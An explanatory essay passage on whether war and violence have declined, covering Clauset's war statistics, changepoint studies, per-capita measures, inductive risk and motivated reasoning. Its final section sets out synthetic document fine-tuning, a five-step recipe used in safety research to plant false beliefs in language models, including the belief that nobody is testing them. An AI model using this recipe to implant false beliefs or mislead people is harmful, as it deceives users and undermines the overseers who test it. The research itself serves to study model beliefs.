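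His counts allow a simpler calculation. In all, there were 24 large wars in 181 years. At one constant rate, the 64 years from 1940 should contain 64 × 24/181 = 8.5 of them. If m is the number expected, a Poisson process produces exactly k with probability

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 5, with m = 8.5, gives 0.15. Researchers conventionally reject a hypothesis when it gives a result this extreme a probability below 0.05, so they would not reject a constant rate based on these counts. Clauset's figure of 62 percent is much higher because it is the probability of such a peace occurring anywhere in the two centuries, while 0.15 is the probability for one fixed period. His test is arguably fairer, since people singled out the years after 1945 because they were peaceful.

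However, data can fail to reject a constant rate without favouring it. If the pre-1940 rate had continued, the later period should have had 10.4 large wars, and the probability of exactly five would be 0.031. If the rate had halved, it should have had 5.2, and the probability of exactly five would be 0.175. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.175/0.031, or about 5.6 in favour of a halved rate over the old one.

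Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in the halving had odds of 1 to 1, which become 5.6 to 1, a credence of 0.85. Someone who began at 0.2 had odds of 1 to 4, which become 1.4 to 1, a credence of 0.59.

This is too generous to the halving, because it was chosen after seeing the data, and 5.2 is almost exactly what happened. A person who only expected some reduction, and thought every size of reduction from nothing to 100 percent equally likely, would have spread her bets over many worse predictions. Averaging over all of them brings the likelihood ratio down to 2.9:

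| Credence in a lower rate before seeing the count | Afterwards, if "lower" means exactly half | Afterwards, if any reduction was equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The starting date also matters, because splitting the record at 1940 puts the outbreak of both world wars in the earlier period. From 1823 to 1913, states began only nine large wars, or about one every ten years. At that rate, 6.3 would be expected in a later period of 64 years, and five or fewer would occur 39 percent of the time. Large wars have therefore been much rarer since 1940 than they were between 1914 and 1939, but hardly rarer than in the century before that.

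Tests on so few wars also miss real changes. Suppose that the old rate were known exactly and that it halved in 1940. A test at the usual 5 percent level would reject the old rate only if the later period had four or fewer large wars. A halved rate produces so few only 41 percent of the time, so the test would miss the decline more often than not. Failing to find a significant decline is therefore not the same as finding evidence that there was none. Clauset says that his modest sample is probably part of the reason the wait is so long.

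The years since 2003 offer a fresher test, because they were not used to choose the hypothesis. In 2025 alone, Russia's war against Ukraine killed more than three times as many people as Clauset's threshold for an entire war. If it was the only war between states to pass that threshold between 2004 and 2025, the count for the period is one, compared with 3.6 expected at the old rate and 1.8 at the halved rate. The likelihood ratio is then about 3 in favour of the halved rate. This is some support for a lower rate, even though the period was not peaceful, but it is very sensitive to a single war. A second such war would have cut the ratio to 1.5, and a third would have slightly favoured the old rate.

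### Looking for the date of a change

Clauset asked whether the record fits a world without change. Other researchers have looked for *changepoints*, dates at which the statistical pattern shifts. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, did this without choosing any dates in advance. Their algorithm puts wars in order of starting date, divides them into segments, and looks for the division that minimises

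misfit within the segments + penalty for the number of segments.

Without the penalty, the algorithm could always improve the fit by cutting the series into more pieces. The penalty is hard to set well when the data are heavy-tailed. When Fagan and colleagues tried standard methods on simulated war data with one known change, most of the methods found the wrong number of changes. They settled on two penalties. One was better for locating real changes but tended to produce a great many false ones when nothing had changed, while the other was better for recognizing when there was no change. They had most confidence in a changepoint when they found it with both penalties.

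They applied this to the Correlates of War data and to a related list compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, both of which include civil wars. Across the two datasets, they found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The changes around 1910 and 1950, which fall on either side of the world wars, are the clearest in the raw Correlates of War figures. The 1994 change appears when deaths are divided by world population. The method found no changes in conflicts between groups other than states, so it doesn't find changes in every dataset.

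This is real evidence that the distribution of war sizes has changed over time. It supports the long peace insofar as war sizes changed again after the era of the world wars. But it doesn't establish that wars since 1950 have been smaller than those before 1910, as a long-run decline would require. The method also ignores the time between wars, so it would miss a change that made wars rarer but no smaller. The dates are rough, since even the best method was typically off by about 15 wars in the first simulated test, which is roughly five years of real wars. Finally, the method tests for sudden breaks, whereas Pinker mostly describes gradual change.

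*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel 2020) cites Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård as identifying both 1950 and 1965 as possible changepoints for wars between states. Hjort's version found 1965 the most likely year, but according to Fagan and colleagues, it allowed only one changepoint and assumed a particular mathematical form for the data. An analysis that allows one changepoint has to describe a rise and a fall with a single date, so 1965 doesn't really contradict 1950. The gap mostly reflects how poorly the data determine the year.

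Two papers try to make the estimate more precise by adding information from outside the death counts. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) pairs battle deaths with how often the word "anti-war" appears in books. This requires assuming that the two series changed at the same moment, which the paper calls a strong assumption. It is doubtful, since people may write more about opposing war during an unpopular war, whether or not wars in general are getting smaller. Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, raise the penalty for changepoints far from dates the analyst thinks plausible, and they use combat deaths from 1816 to 2007 as one of their examples. In simulations of sleep data, this improved accuracy even when the suggested times were wrong by an hour or two. With war, the suggested dates come from people who already know how the twentieth century went. A changepoint near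 a suggested date is therefore weaker evidence than one found without such a suggestion, and Fagan and colleagues avoided fixed dates for much the same reason.

### Deaths, deaths per head and wars per pair of states

Some of the disagreement comes from dividing war deaths by population. World population grew more than sixfold between 1816 and 2007. If wars had stayed as frequent and as deadly, war deaths per person would still have fallen by more than 80 percent.

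Van Weezel's results depend on whether wars are measured by raw deaths or deaths per head. He took 570 wars from Gleditsch's list, including civil wars, and tested whether the share of wars above various sizes fell after each possible turning point. With raw deaths, the average probability of a decline never rose above 0.37. This average slightly understates the evidence for a decline because it includes the minimum size of 1,000 deaths, where no decline is possible because every war in the list reaches it. Excluding that size would raise the peak to only about 0.42. With deaths per head, the average probability passed 0.66, his threshold for a likely decline, in 1940 and stayed above it. The most likely turning point was 1947. For most sizes, wars after 1947 reached a given number of deaths per head about half as often as expected from earlier wars.

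Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by population to study the causes of war. This means assuming that everyone on earth contributes equally to every conflict, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally worse. He says there is little evidence that wars grow in step with population. If they don't, a falling rate per head may reflect births and medicine more than peace. Deaths per head, unlike raw deaths, have clearly fallen, and they are still the right measure of an average person's chance of dying in a war. Clauset accepts that the figure has other uses.

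The number of countries raises a similar problem. Fifty states form 1,225 possible pairs, and 190 states form 17,955. Dividing wars by the number of pairs, as some researchers do, would make war appear to decline steeply even if the number of wars stayed the same. In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted only pairs of states that could plausibly fight, such as neighbours or pairs that include a major power. On that measure he found no steady decline over two centuries, though conflict became rarer after the Cold War. His measure avoids counting Bolivia and Nepal as a peaceful pair, but it requires researchers to judge which countries can reach each other.

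The strongest result in favour of a decline comes from counting only conventional wars. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used the Project Mars database, which covers such wars from 1800 to 2011, and found a large drop in how often they began after 1950. The drop remained when they kept only wars with more than the median number of soldiers killed, and it became clearer when they used deaths per head of population. They also calculated the probability of a decline for people starting from a wide range of prior beliefs, which is better than reporting only whether the result is statistically significant.

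This finding is about how often wars occur, which studies of war sizes can't detect. But conventional wars are those in which armies fight openly. If fighters have switched to guerrilla tactics, the count falls even if the world hasn't become correspondingly more peaceful. The choice of 1950 isn't independent evidence, because Fagan's team had already found a change around that year in data covering some of the same history. Clauset counted all wars between states and found that the times between them since 1823 are consistent with a constant rate. Both results can be true, because the two databases include different wars.

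### What the researchers disagree about

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept that war sizes are heavy-tailed and that a war worse than any before it could happen. Spagat would lean towards a decline, but his position is close to "we cannot say", since he describes the contest as "more or less a dead heat" if one looks only at the sizes and timing of wars.

They disagree about whether other evidence can settle the question. Spagat imagines a losing team that wins four games in a row. The streak might be chance, but if the team has just hired a celebrated coach and several good players, a forecaster would be foolish to ignore them. Pinker lists comparable changes relevant to war, including the near disappearance of territorial conquest, shorter military service, less conscription, and lower military spending relative to the economy. He adds that scholars had noticed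 many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so nobody invented them afterwards to explain a period of peace that was due to chance.

Cirillo and Taleb think Pinker explains a drop in risk before establishing that there was one. They compare him to the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was plainly in decline and asked how much of the decline was due to moral feelings. The century that followed was the most murderous in history. They also mention the economist Ben Bernanke, who in 2004, three years before the financial crisis, explained why the economy had become so stable.

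Spagat and Pinker have the stronger general argument. Knowledge about alliances, armies and laws is evidence about the risk of war, and no statistical principle requires ignoring it. But that knowledge has to include evidence that war could become more likely. Clauset lists changes that could raise the risk, such as collapsing alliances, democracies turning into autocracies, and weakening trade. Some of Pinker's own evidence also looks weaker now. When he argued that the long peace was probably not luck, he gave a Russian invasion of Europe as one example of a war that had become less likely. Russia has since invaded Ukraine and declared parts of it annexed.

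They also disagree about what it would mean for war to become less dangerous. Pinker, whose claim is about the chance of war, holds that this chance can fall while the worst imaginable war becomes more destructive, and that it is then meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall. Cirillo and Taleb, whose claim is about expected deaths, call it incoherent to say that violence has dropped but the risk of extreme events may not have, because the extremes almost entirely determine the average. If the yearly chance of a world war fell from 2 percent to 1 percent while its likely toll rose from 50 million deaths to 200 million, such a war would be half as likely, but expected deaths would double from 1 million a year to 2 million.

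## How facts and moral judgements shape each other in this debate

Whether war has become less dangerous depends partly on whether "dangerous" refers to the likelihood of war or the expected number of deaths, and no data can settle which matters more. Measuring violence requires several such choices, some of them moral. Facts can also give people good reasons to change their moral views. People sometimes adjust their factual beliefs to fit their morals, which is harder to defend.

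### Deaths per head or deaths in total

Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* contains a table of the deadliest wars and atrocities, adapted from a list by Matthew White, who compiles historical death tolls. In total deaths, the Second World War comes first with 55 million, and the An Lushan revolt in eighth-century China comes fourth with 36 million. Pinker then converts each toll to its equivalent in the mid-twentieth century:

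equivalent toll = deaths × (mid-twentieth-century world population ÷ world population at the time)

By his figures, the world had about 11.9 times as many people in the mid-twentieth century as during the revolt, so 36 million deaths then are equivalent to 429 million. Adjusted this way, the revolt rises to first place and the Second World War falls to ninth.

The figure of 36 million comes from unreliable censuses. White himself later reduced it to 13 million, as Jones notes in *The darker angels of our nature*, a blog post about the controversy over Pinker's book. But scaled for world population, even 13 million becomes 155 million, nearly three times the toll of the Second World War. The revolt would rank below the war only if it had killed fewer than about 4.6 million people. The ranking therefore depends more on the choice of denominator than on the quality of the Chinese census.

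Pinker divides death tolls by population because he wants to know how likely a person living at the time was to become a victim. This is the natural measure for someone wondering which century she would rather be born into. Someone who thinks every death is an equal loss, whenever it happens, has a reason to compare total deaths instead, and will find it strange to count one death in the eighth century as equal to twelve in the twentieth.

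Totals have strange implications too. A reader's comment on Kling's blog post *Measuring violence* imagines that humanity colonises the galaxy and grows a millionfold while its death rate from violence plummets. Far more people die violently than before, yet the commenter clearly prefers that future. Rates can mislead as well. If a population doubles while the number of killings stays the same, the rate halves, although just as many people are killed. Both measures are accurate, but the rate measures how safe people are, while the total measures how much killing there is.

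Part of the dispute over the denominator is factual, however. The Scientific American article *Steven Pinker* reports an objection by the anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, who argue that deaths per 100,000 people ignore how population size itself affects war deaths. If a large society can't send as big a share of its people into battle as a small one can, its death rate will be lower even if it is no more peaceful. Falk and Hildebolt concluded from their own data that groups without states are, on average, neither more nor less violent than organised societies. More data could show whether they are right, but not whether a death should count for more when the world has fewer people.

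The ranking of atrocities also depends on whether deaths are counted in total or per year. Pinker's table ranks the Middle Eastern slave trade third, with the equivalent of 132 million deaths, but those deaths occurred over roughly 1,200 years, or about 110,000 a year. The Second World War ranks six places lower, but it killed about nine million people a year, some eighty times as many.

The charity evaluator GiveWell avoided this problem by using some of Pinker's data to estimate deaths per head per year for each century since the fifth century BC. The thirteenth and seventeenth centuries looked at least as bloody as the twentieth, though this result depended on very imprecise death tolls for a handful of atrocities. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* describes a similar analysis in which deaths from wars and atrocities offset the fall in European homicide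 between the Middle Ages and the Enlightenment. So Pinker can be right that homicide declined over those centuries even if violent death as a whole did not.

### What counts as violence

Pinker lists what he counts as violence instead of defining it: homicide, assault, rape, robbery and kidnapping, by individuals or institutions. Institutional violence includes war, genocide, corporal and capital punishment, and deliberate famines. He excludes economic inequality, low pay and pollution. These may be bad, he writes, but "you can't write a coherent book on the topic of 'bad things.'" That is a sensible reason for a narrow list, since nobody could explain the history of all harms at once.

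Applying even a narrow list takes moral judgement. Pinker's table attributes 40 million deaths to Mao Zedong, most of them from famine that the government caused. To call a famine deliberate, a historian has to decide whether the rulers wanted people to starve, knew that they would, or merely failed to help. If they merely failed to help, whether the famine counts as deliberate depends on what rulers owe to hungry people.

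Death tolls also leave out much of the harm of slavery and conquest. The table lists 19 million deaths in the Middle Eastern slave trade and 20 million in the annihilation of the American Indians. But a slave who survives adds nothing to a death toll, even though slavery amounts to a kidnapping that never ends. A toll includes the people killed in a colonial massacre, but not the decades in which others obeyed because they remembered it. Pinker partly makes up for this by treating the abolition of slavery as a decline in violence in its own right, but his graphs have no comparable line for colonial rule.

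Historians make these points in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), edited by Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale. Its chapters cover subjects such as British imperial violence, indigenous peoples, and sexual and racial violence. Jones reports that the editors accuse Pinker of trusting dubious sources, exaggerating the violence of the past, attacking straw men and taking a very Western point of view. The first two charges are about facts, and the An Lushan figure is a good example of both.

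Other complaints in the book concern what to count. Contributors observe that the civil wars of the Cold War killed far more people through their aftermath than through the fighting. A death toll that omits these deaths is seriously incomplete, but including them isn't enough to reverse a trend. Older wars also caused hunger and disease, and often nobody recorded the victims. Counting such deaths would raise the toll of every period, and the trend would change only if indirect deaths had grown relative to direct ones.

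Some critics object to the book's politics. Herman and Peterson's *Reality Denial* calls it an apology for "Western-imperial violence" and ties its warm reception in the press to the wars the United States was then fighting. But a claim's popularity among people who find it convenient isn't evidence against it. A stronger version of the complaint is that if a list of violent acts omits harms inflicted mostly by powerful countries, those countries will look peaceful even if the arithmetic is correct.

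A count of deaths gives no weight to the threat of nuclear war until such a war happens. Yet Pinker's list includes robbery, and a robber can take a wallet at gunpoint without injuring anyone. By that standard, threatening to destroy a city might be violent too. Someone who doesn't want to define violence that broadly can still count expected deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that every year brings a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people. The expected toll would be 500,000 deaths a year, about twice as many as organised violence caused in 2025.

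### Claims that mix fact and value

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova defines a *mixed claim* as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test it, a psychologist has to decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, or functioning well, which is a judgement about what is good for people.

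"Violence has declined" fits the definition. It relates violence to time, and anyone who measures violence has to decide which harms to group together and how to weigh them. Alexandrova mentions that other philosophers had already found moral content in the scientific study of aggression, rape and spousal abuse.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could remove the moral part of a mixed claim. Under his proposal, the mixed claim about violence would become a conditional one: *if* violence means homicides per head, then violence in England has fallen since the Middle Ages. People can accept this without agreeing that homicides per head are the right measure of violence.

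Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which definition goes after the "if". Popular usage can't settle the choice because the public disagrees, and there are too many definitions to test them all. Leaving the choice to philosophers is also a problem, since value judgements recur throughout the research and researchers learn things that improve those judgements. Scholars of divorce, for example, knew what happened to divorced people, and this led them to study divorce as a chance for personal growth as well as a loss.

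Her second point is weaker for violence than for well-being, because serious researchers use only a few measures and can report them all. Her third point is stronger, because a single "if" at the start of a study wouldn't cover the choices researchers had to make before calculating anything. Bowles had to decide whether settlers' killings of the Ache counted as hunter-gatherer warfare, and Cirillo and Taleb had to decide whether the Mongol invasions were one event or several.

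Alexandrova sees two dangers in mixed claims. *Imposition* occurs when researchers build in a value that the people they study have good reason to reject. *Inattention* occurs when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She cites a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply what "evaluation" means. She recommends making the hidden values explicit, checking whether the finding holds despite disagreement about them, and consulting the people concerned.

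English homicide can illustrate the second remedy. England's population has grown from roughly five million around 1300 to about 57 million. If the homicide rate fell fiftyfold, as Pinker estimates, the number of killings also fell, by roughly three-quarters. If the rate fell only twelvefold, a cautious figure that allows for advances in medicine and poor medieval records, about as many people are killed each year now as in 1300. The claim that English people are safer holds whether killings are measured per person or in total, but the claim that there is less killing in England may not. In van Weezel's analysis of war, the evidence of a decline depended even more heavily on dividing by population.

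### How much evidence is enough

After choosing a measure, a researcher has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to assert that violence has declined. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this requires a moral judgement too:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much is enough.
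3. How much is enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists.

As Elliott (2011) recounts, Rudner thought that a claim about the safe dose of a toxic ingredient in a drug needs more evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term *inductive risk* for the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, weighed by how bad the consequences of each error would be.

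A little algebra makes step 3 exact. Let p be the credence in a claim, a the harm of accepting it if it is false, and b the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected harm of (1 − p)a, and rejecting has an expected harm of pb. Accepting is therefore better when

p > a / (a + b).

If wrongly calling a drug safe is 99 times as harmful as wrongly calling it unsafe, calling it safe requires a credence above 0.99 that it is. If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be for a claim about belt buckles, a credence above 0.5 is enough.

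A defence minister and a teacher might have the same evidence and the same credence, 0.75, that large wars have become rarer. Clauset's counts could justify that figure for someone who began at even odds. The minister would disband the civil defence service if she accepted the claim, and might think false reassurance nine times as harmful as a false alarm. She would then need a credence of 0.9 to accept the claim, so she should not accept it. The teacher fears that pupils will give up on diplomacy, and might think needless despair twice as harmful as needless hope. He would need a credence of only one third, so he should accept it.

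Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument, notably in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace evidence. The minister may therefore ask for stronger proof because lives are at stake, but she may not lower her credence in a decline in war merely because it would embarrass her ministry.

Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. A hypothesis can inform many decisions, and an error would do more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold for accepting it suits them all. He argued that scientists should therefore neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. In the example, a historian can tell both the minister and the teacher "0.75" without having an opinion about civil defence or education. This fits the scoring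 rules used in forecasting, which reward forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe, whatever anyone plans to do with it.

Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.75 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.75 is the right figure. This reply isn't very damaging, since reporting 0.75 when 0.7 would be better rarely does much harm. Douglas has a better objection. She found that scientists studying whether dioxins cause cancer had to set a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data and choose between causal models before they had any result to report, and that these choices traded one kind of error against another.

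Research on violence involves the same trade-off. Fagan and colleagues had to set a penalty for changepoints that balanced the risk of finding false changes against the risk of missing real ones. Thomson and Halstead doubled their count of violent deaths among ancient skeletons, a correction that would make prehistory look too peaceful if it were too small and too violent if it were too large. Readers can't see these choices if they receive only the final probability.

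Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid moral judgements by wording their findings carefully. They can give a range instead of a number, say that they know only the order of magnitude, or put a doubtful assumption into an "if" clause. A sufficiently hedged claim is beyond reasonable doubt, so its author doesn't need to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives its authors rules for expressing uncertainty.

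How well this works depends on the part of the violence debate:

| Hedged statement | Secure? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War | Yes | Yes |
| An English person's yearly risk of being murdered is many times lower than in the Middle Ages | Yes | Yes |
| If undetected killings doubled the true number, prehistoric hunter-gatherers died violently more often than people in the twentieth century | Fairly | Only to someone who can judge the "if" |
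| Large wars now begin at a rate somewhere between the old rate and less than half of it | Fairly | Hardly |

Where the records are good, a hedged statement loses little of its usefulness. But for the risk of war, a statement safe enough to satisfy Betz is too vague to help the minister, so someone has to give her a narrower range and risk being wrong. A published response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, makes the related point that if only hedged claims were beyond reasonable doubt, no jury could ever find a defendant guilty.

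Rudner and Douglas are therefore right that moral judgement can't be removed entirely, and Stamenkovic (2024) confirms that philosophers of science have been moving towards their view for decades. But very few people who ask about violence need a yes or no, as the minister does. For the rest, Jeffrey's probabilities and Betz's conditions work well together, with an AI system giving a probability for the disputed trend and stating the measure and main assumptions behind it. *To hedge or not to hedge* defends hedging particularly where the plain claim would depend on standards of evaluation that people don't widely share, such as whether to measure violence by deaths per head or total deaths.

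### What should change if the decline is doubtful

Facts can also legitimately bear on values. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) describe a rational person as someone whose values can depend on her factual beliefs but not the reverse. If she learns that animals feel pain much as humans do, she may come to want a world in which nobody eats them, but wanting that world should not affect her estimate of how much pain they feel. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Alexandrova quotes, adds that although no value follows logically from facts alone, no scientific theory follows logically from its evidence either. Facts can still support values, as evidence can support theories.

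The decline of violence supports some commitments much more than others. The judgement that cruelty is wrong doesn't depend on it at all. The case for protecting courts and liberal democracy depends on it in part, since reducing violence is one of several reasons to value them. Confidence that humanity is becoming more peaceful depends almost entirely on it.

To see how far each should move, treat a commitment as a claim V that a person can believe more or less strongly, and let D be the claim that violence has declined. Then

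credence in V = (credence in V if D is true) × (credence in D) + (credence in V if D is false) × (1 − credence in D).

If credence in the decline falls from 0.9 to 0.5, credence in V falls by 0.4 times the difference between the two conditional credences. The conditional credences below are invented, but they suit a fairly typical admirer of modern institutions:

| Commitment | If violence declined | If it did not | Credence when the decline is at 0.9 | Credence when the decline is at 0.5 |
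|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty is wrong | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Courts and liberal democracy deserve protection | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Humanity is becoming more peaceful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

So a large loss of confidence in the decline should barely affect support for the institutions. The figure of 0.85 is high partly because courts have other merits, such as fairness, and partly because they may have prevented a great deal of violence even if the total didn't fall. Someone who valued the institutions only for reducing violence might put 0.5 in that column instead, and her credence would rightly drop from about 0.91 to 0.73.

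Doubts about the trend should strengthen some commitments. If war is no less likely than it used to be, the case for spending money on peacekeeping is probably stronger than it seemed. Such doubts can also make preventing cruelty more urgent, though cruelty is equally wrong whatever the trend.

A person or an AI model could let doubts about the statistics weaken a value that never depended on them, or could protect a value by refusing to doubt the statistics. The second mistake is tempting for anyone whose confidence in progress matters a lot to them, because doubting the statistics would weaken that confidence, even if it left the value intact.

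### When people adjust the facts to fit their morals

The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested whether people make the second mistake. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, they asked 1,567 visitors to a morality website about the death penalty, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research, and teaching teenagers about condoms. Participants rated from one to seven how wrong each practice was even if it achieved its aims, then estimated its benefits and costs. The more they thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were. The same pattern appeared for the other three issues.

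The words "even if" matter because they isolate the part of a moral view that doesn't depend on results. It is reasonable to oppose the death penalty because it doesn't deter crime. But people who would oppose it even if it did have no obvious reason to think it doesn't, and yet they mostly thought so. This association between moral view and factual belief was stronger among conservatives but also present among liberals, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*. It was also stronger among people who had firm moral convictions and considered themselves well informed.

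A survey can't establish which belief came first, so Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment, which *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes in detail. Participants gave their views on the death penalty before and after reading an essay for or against it. The essays discussed only whether execution is right in itself and never mentioned deterrence or wrongful convictions. Readers of the opposing essay came to think the death penalty more immoral, and their factual beliefs changed too. They now thought that it prevented less crime and killed more innocent people. Readers of the supporting essay moved the other way on all three.

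Other experiments suggest that moral views don't have to change to have this effect. Barron and colleagues asked Americans how likely six factual statements were to be true, on topics such as migration and abortion. Half of the participants first said how far they agreed with a moral statement on each topic. Among the roughly 760 people in this comparison, the gap between left and right in these ratings was 0.27 points on a five-point scale when the researchers asked only about facts, and 0.47 points when they asked about values first.

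The whole group's beliefs hardly shifted, because the two sides moved in opposite directions. Participants did not, however, adjust their beliefs to excuse keeping money they could have donated. The effect of values is small in absolute terms, and some participants may have been showing loyalty to their side rather than reporting what they believed. But they had received only a reminder of their values, with no new information or argument.

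Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka found something similar when they asked people how much danger a child was in while left alone, varying only the mother's reason for leaving. According to WGBH's *Why do we judge parents for putting kids at perceived but unreal* (2016), the more people disapproved of her reason, the more danger they estimated. The researchers had expected people to estimate the danger more accurately if they could first say separately that the mother had done wrong, but UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that the estimates became even more inflated. This suggests that asking about facts and values in turn may not be enough to keep them apart.

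However, people can keep facts and moral judgements apart. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "forbidden base rates", statistics that would improve a prediction but that a moral community finds offensive to use. In one experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive choosing where to sell home insurance. In three towns, 10 percent of houses suffered fire or burglary each year, and in three others less than 1 percent did. Some students also learned that the high-risk towns were 85 percent Black, others that they were 85 percent White, and the rest learned nothing about race.

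Students with liberal views on race were the most likely to want equal insurance prices everywhere when the risky towns were Black. Their agreement averaged 6.6 out of 9, compared with 4.9 for the next highest group, moderates who read the same version. Liberals were also the angriest at an executive who refused to insure those towns. But they were no more likely than other students to deny that the risk figures were accurate. They said using the figures would be wrong even if the figures were true.

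In a second experiment, 330 participants played an insurance agent and priced a policy for a house in a high-risk area. The suggested prices were $1,000 based on the area's risk or $430 if everyone in the city paid the same. Some participants then learned that 70 percent of the area's residents were Black, and they could revise their price. Liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. Of the 52 liberals, 27 lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals who had used the risk figures without knowing they were linked to race also expressed more interest in attending a rally for racial equality.

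These participants reasoned as they should, according to the argument about values and facts, by leaving the statistic alone and adding a moral premise about when it is fair to use it. This evidence is limited, because the test of whether liberals denied the figures involved only about 40 people and could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the difference from Liu and Ditto's results has a plausible explanation. Tetlock's team gave participants the risk figures as part of the story, which left little to argue about. Liu and Ditto asked about deterrence and wrongful executions, on which participants had to rely on what they already half believed. People may distort facts mainly when the facts are uncertain.

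Many people don't regard this as a fault. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support, such as that a friend was innocent. People may therefore be following a standard that others share when they think it disloyal to humanity to doubt its progress, or disrespectful to indigenous peoples to call their ancestors violent.

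Both sides of the argument over violence have moral reasons to prefer their own answer, so pointing out an opponent's motives can't settle it. But these experiments give a reason to trust some of the evidence more than the rest. A modern reader has much less room to find what she hoped for in an English coroner's roll than in an estimate of prehistoric killing that doubles or halves depending on a single guess.

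## How training documents change a model's beliefs and values

A developer can make a language model treat a claim as true, with or without evidence for it, by training the model on documents that assert the claim. The standard technique, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, is further training on machine-written documents of this kind. Safety researchers use it to put false beliefs into models they want to study, such as the belief that nobody is testing the model. Companies have begun to use similar documents to teach values.

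Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the technique on 24 false facts. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has five steps:

1. *Describe a world.* The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. *Plan the documents.* A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then thinks up specific documents of each kind.
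3. *Write and revise.* The language model writes about 40,000 documents, each roughly 500 tokens long, then criticises and revises them.
4. *Train on them as ordinary text.* The model under study learns to predict the documents, as in pretraining. The researchers mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag before each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model brings up the claim in unrelated answers.
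5. *Probe the belief.* The researchers question the model directly, ask about things that would follow from the claim, and then challenge it.

The documents for one fact cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

Step 4 uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. Suppose a recipe calls for an oven at 450°F and the model gave that number a probability of 0.01, for a penalty of 4.6. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.1. The calculation is the same whether or not 450°F is the correct temperature.

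In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Whether models have beliefs the way people do is a separate question.

### Which false facts took hold

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by how badly they clashed with what the model, Llama 3.3 70B, already knew:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, though the original model often found it plausible already |
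| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly took hold |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Took hold in some settings and collapsed in others |

A model might repeat a sentence it has memorised without using it in other tasks. To check for this, the researchers set tasks in which the fact mattered but was not mentioned. They asked the model with the false belief about baking cakes to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model generally used the false temperature. Some false beliefs also affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's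 estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The models also mostly kept their new beliefs when challenged. The researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented world. Extra thinking time made almost no difference. The exceptions were blatant errors, such as the inverse cube law, which a model could use to solve physics problems and then correctly call false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

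Two other methods worked less well. A persuasive prompt changed the model's answers, but the model often dropped the false fact when challenged. Directly editing the parts of the network that store a fact mostly failed.

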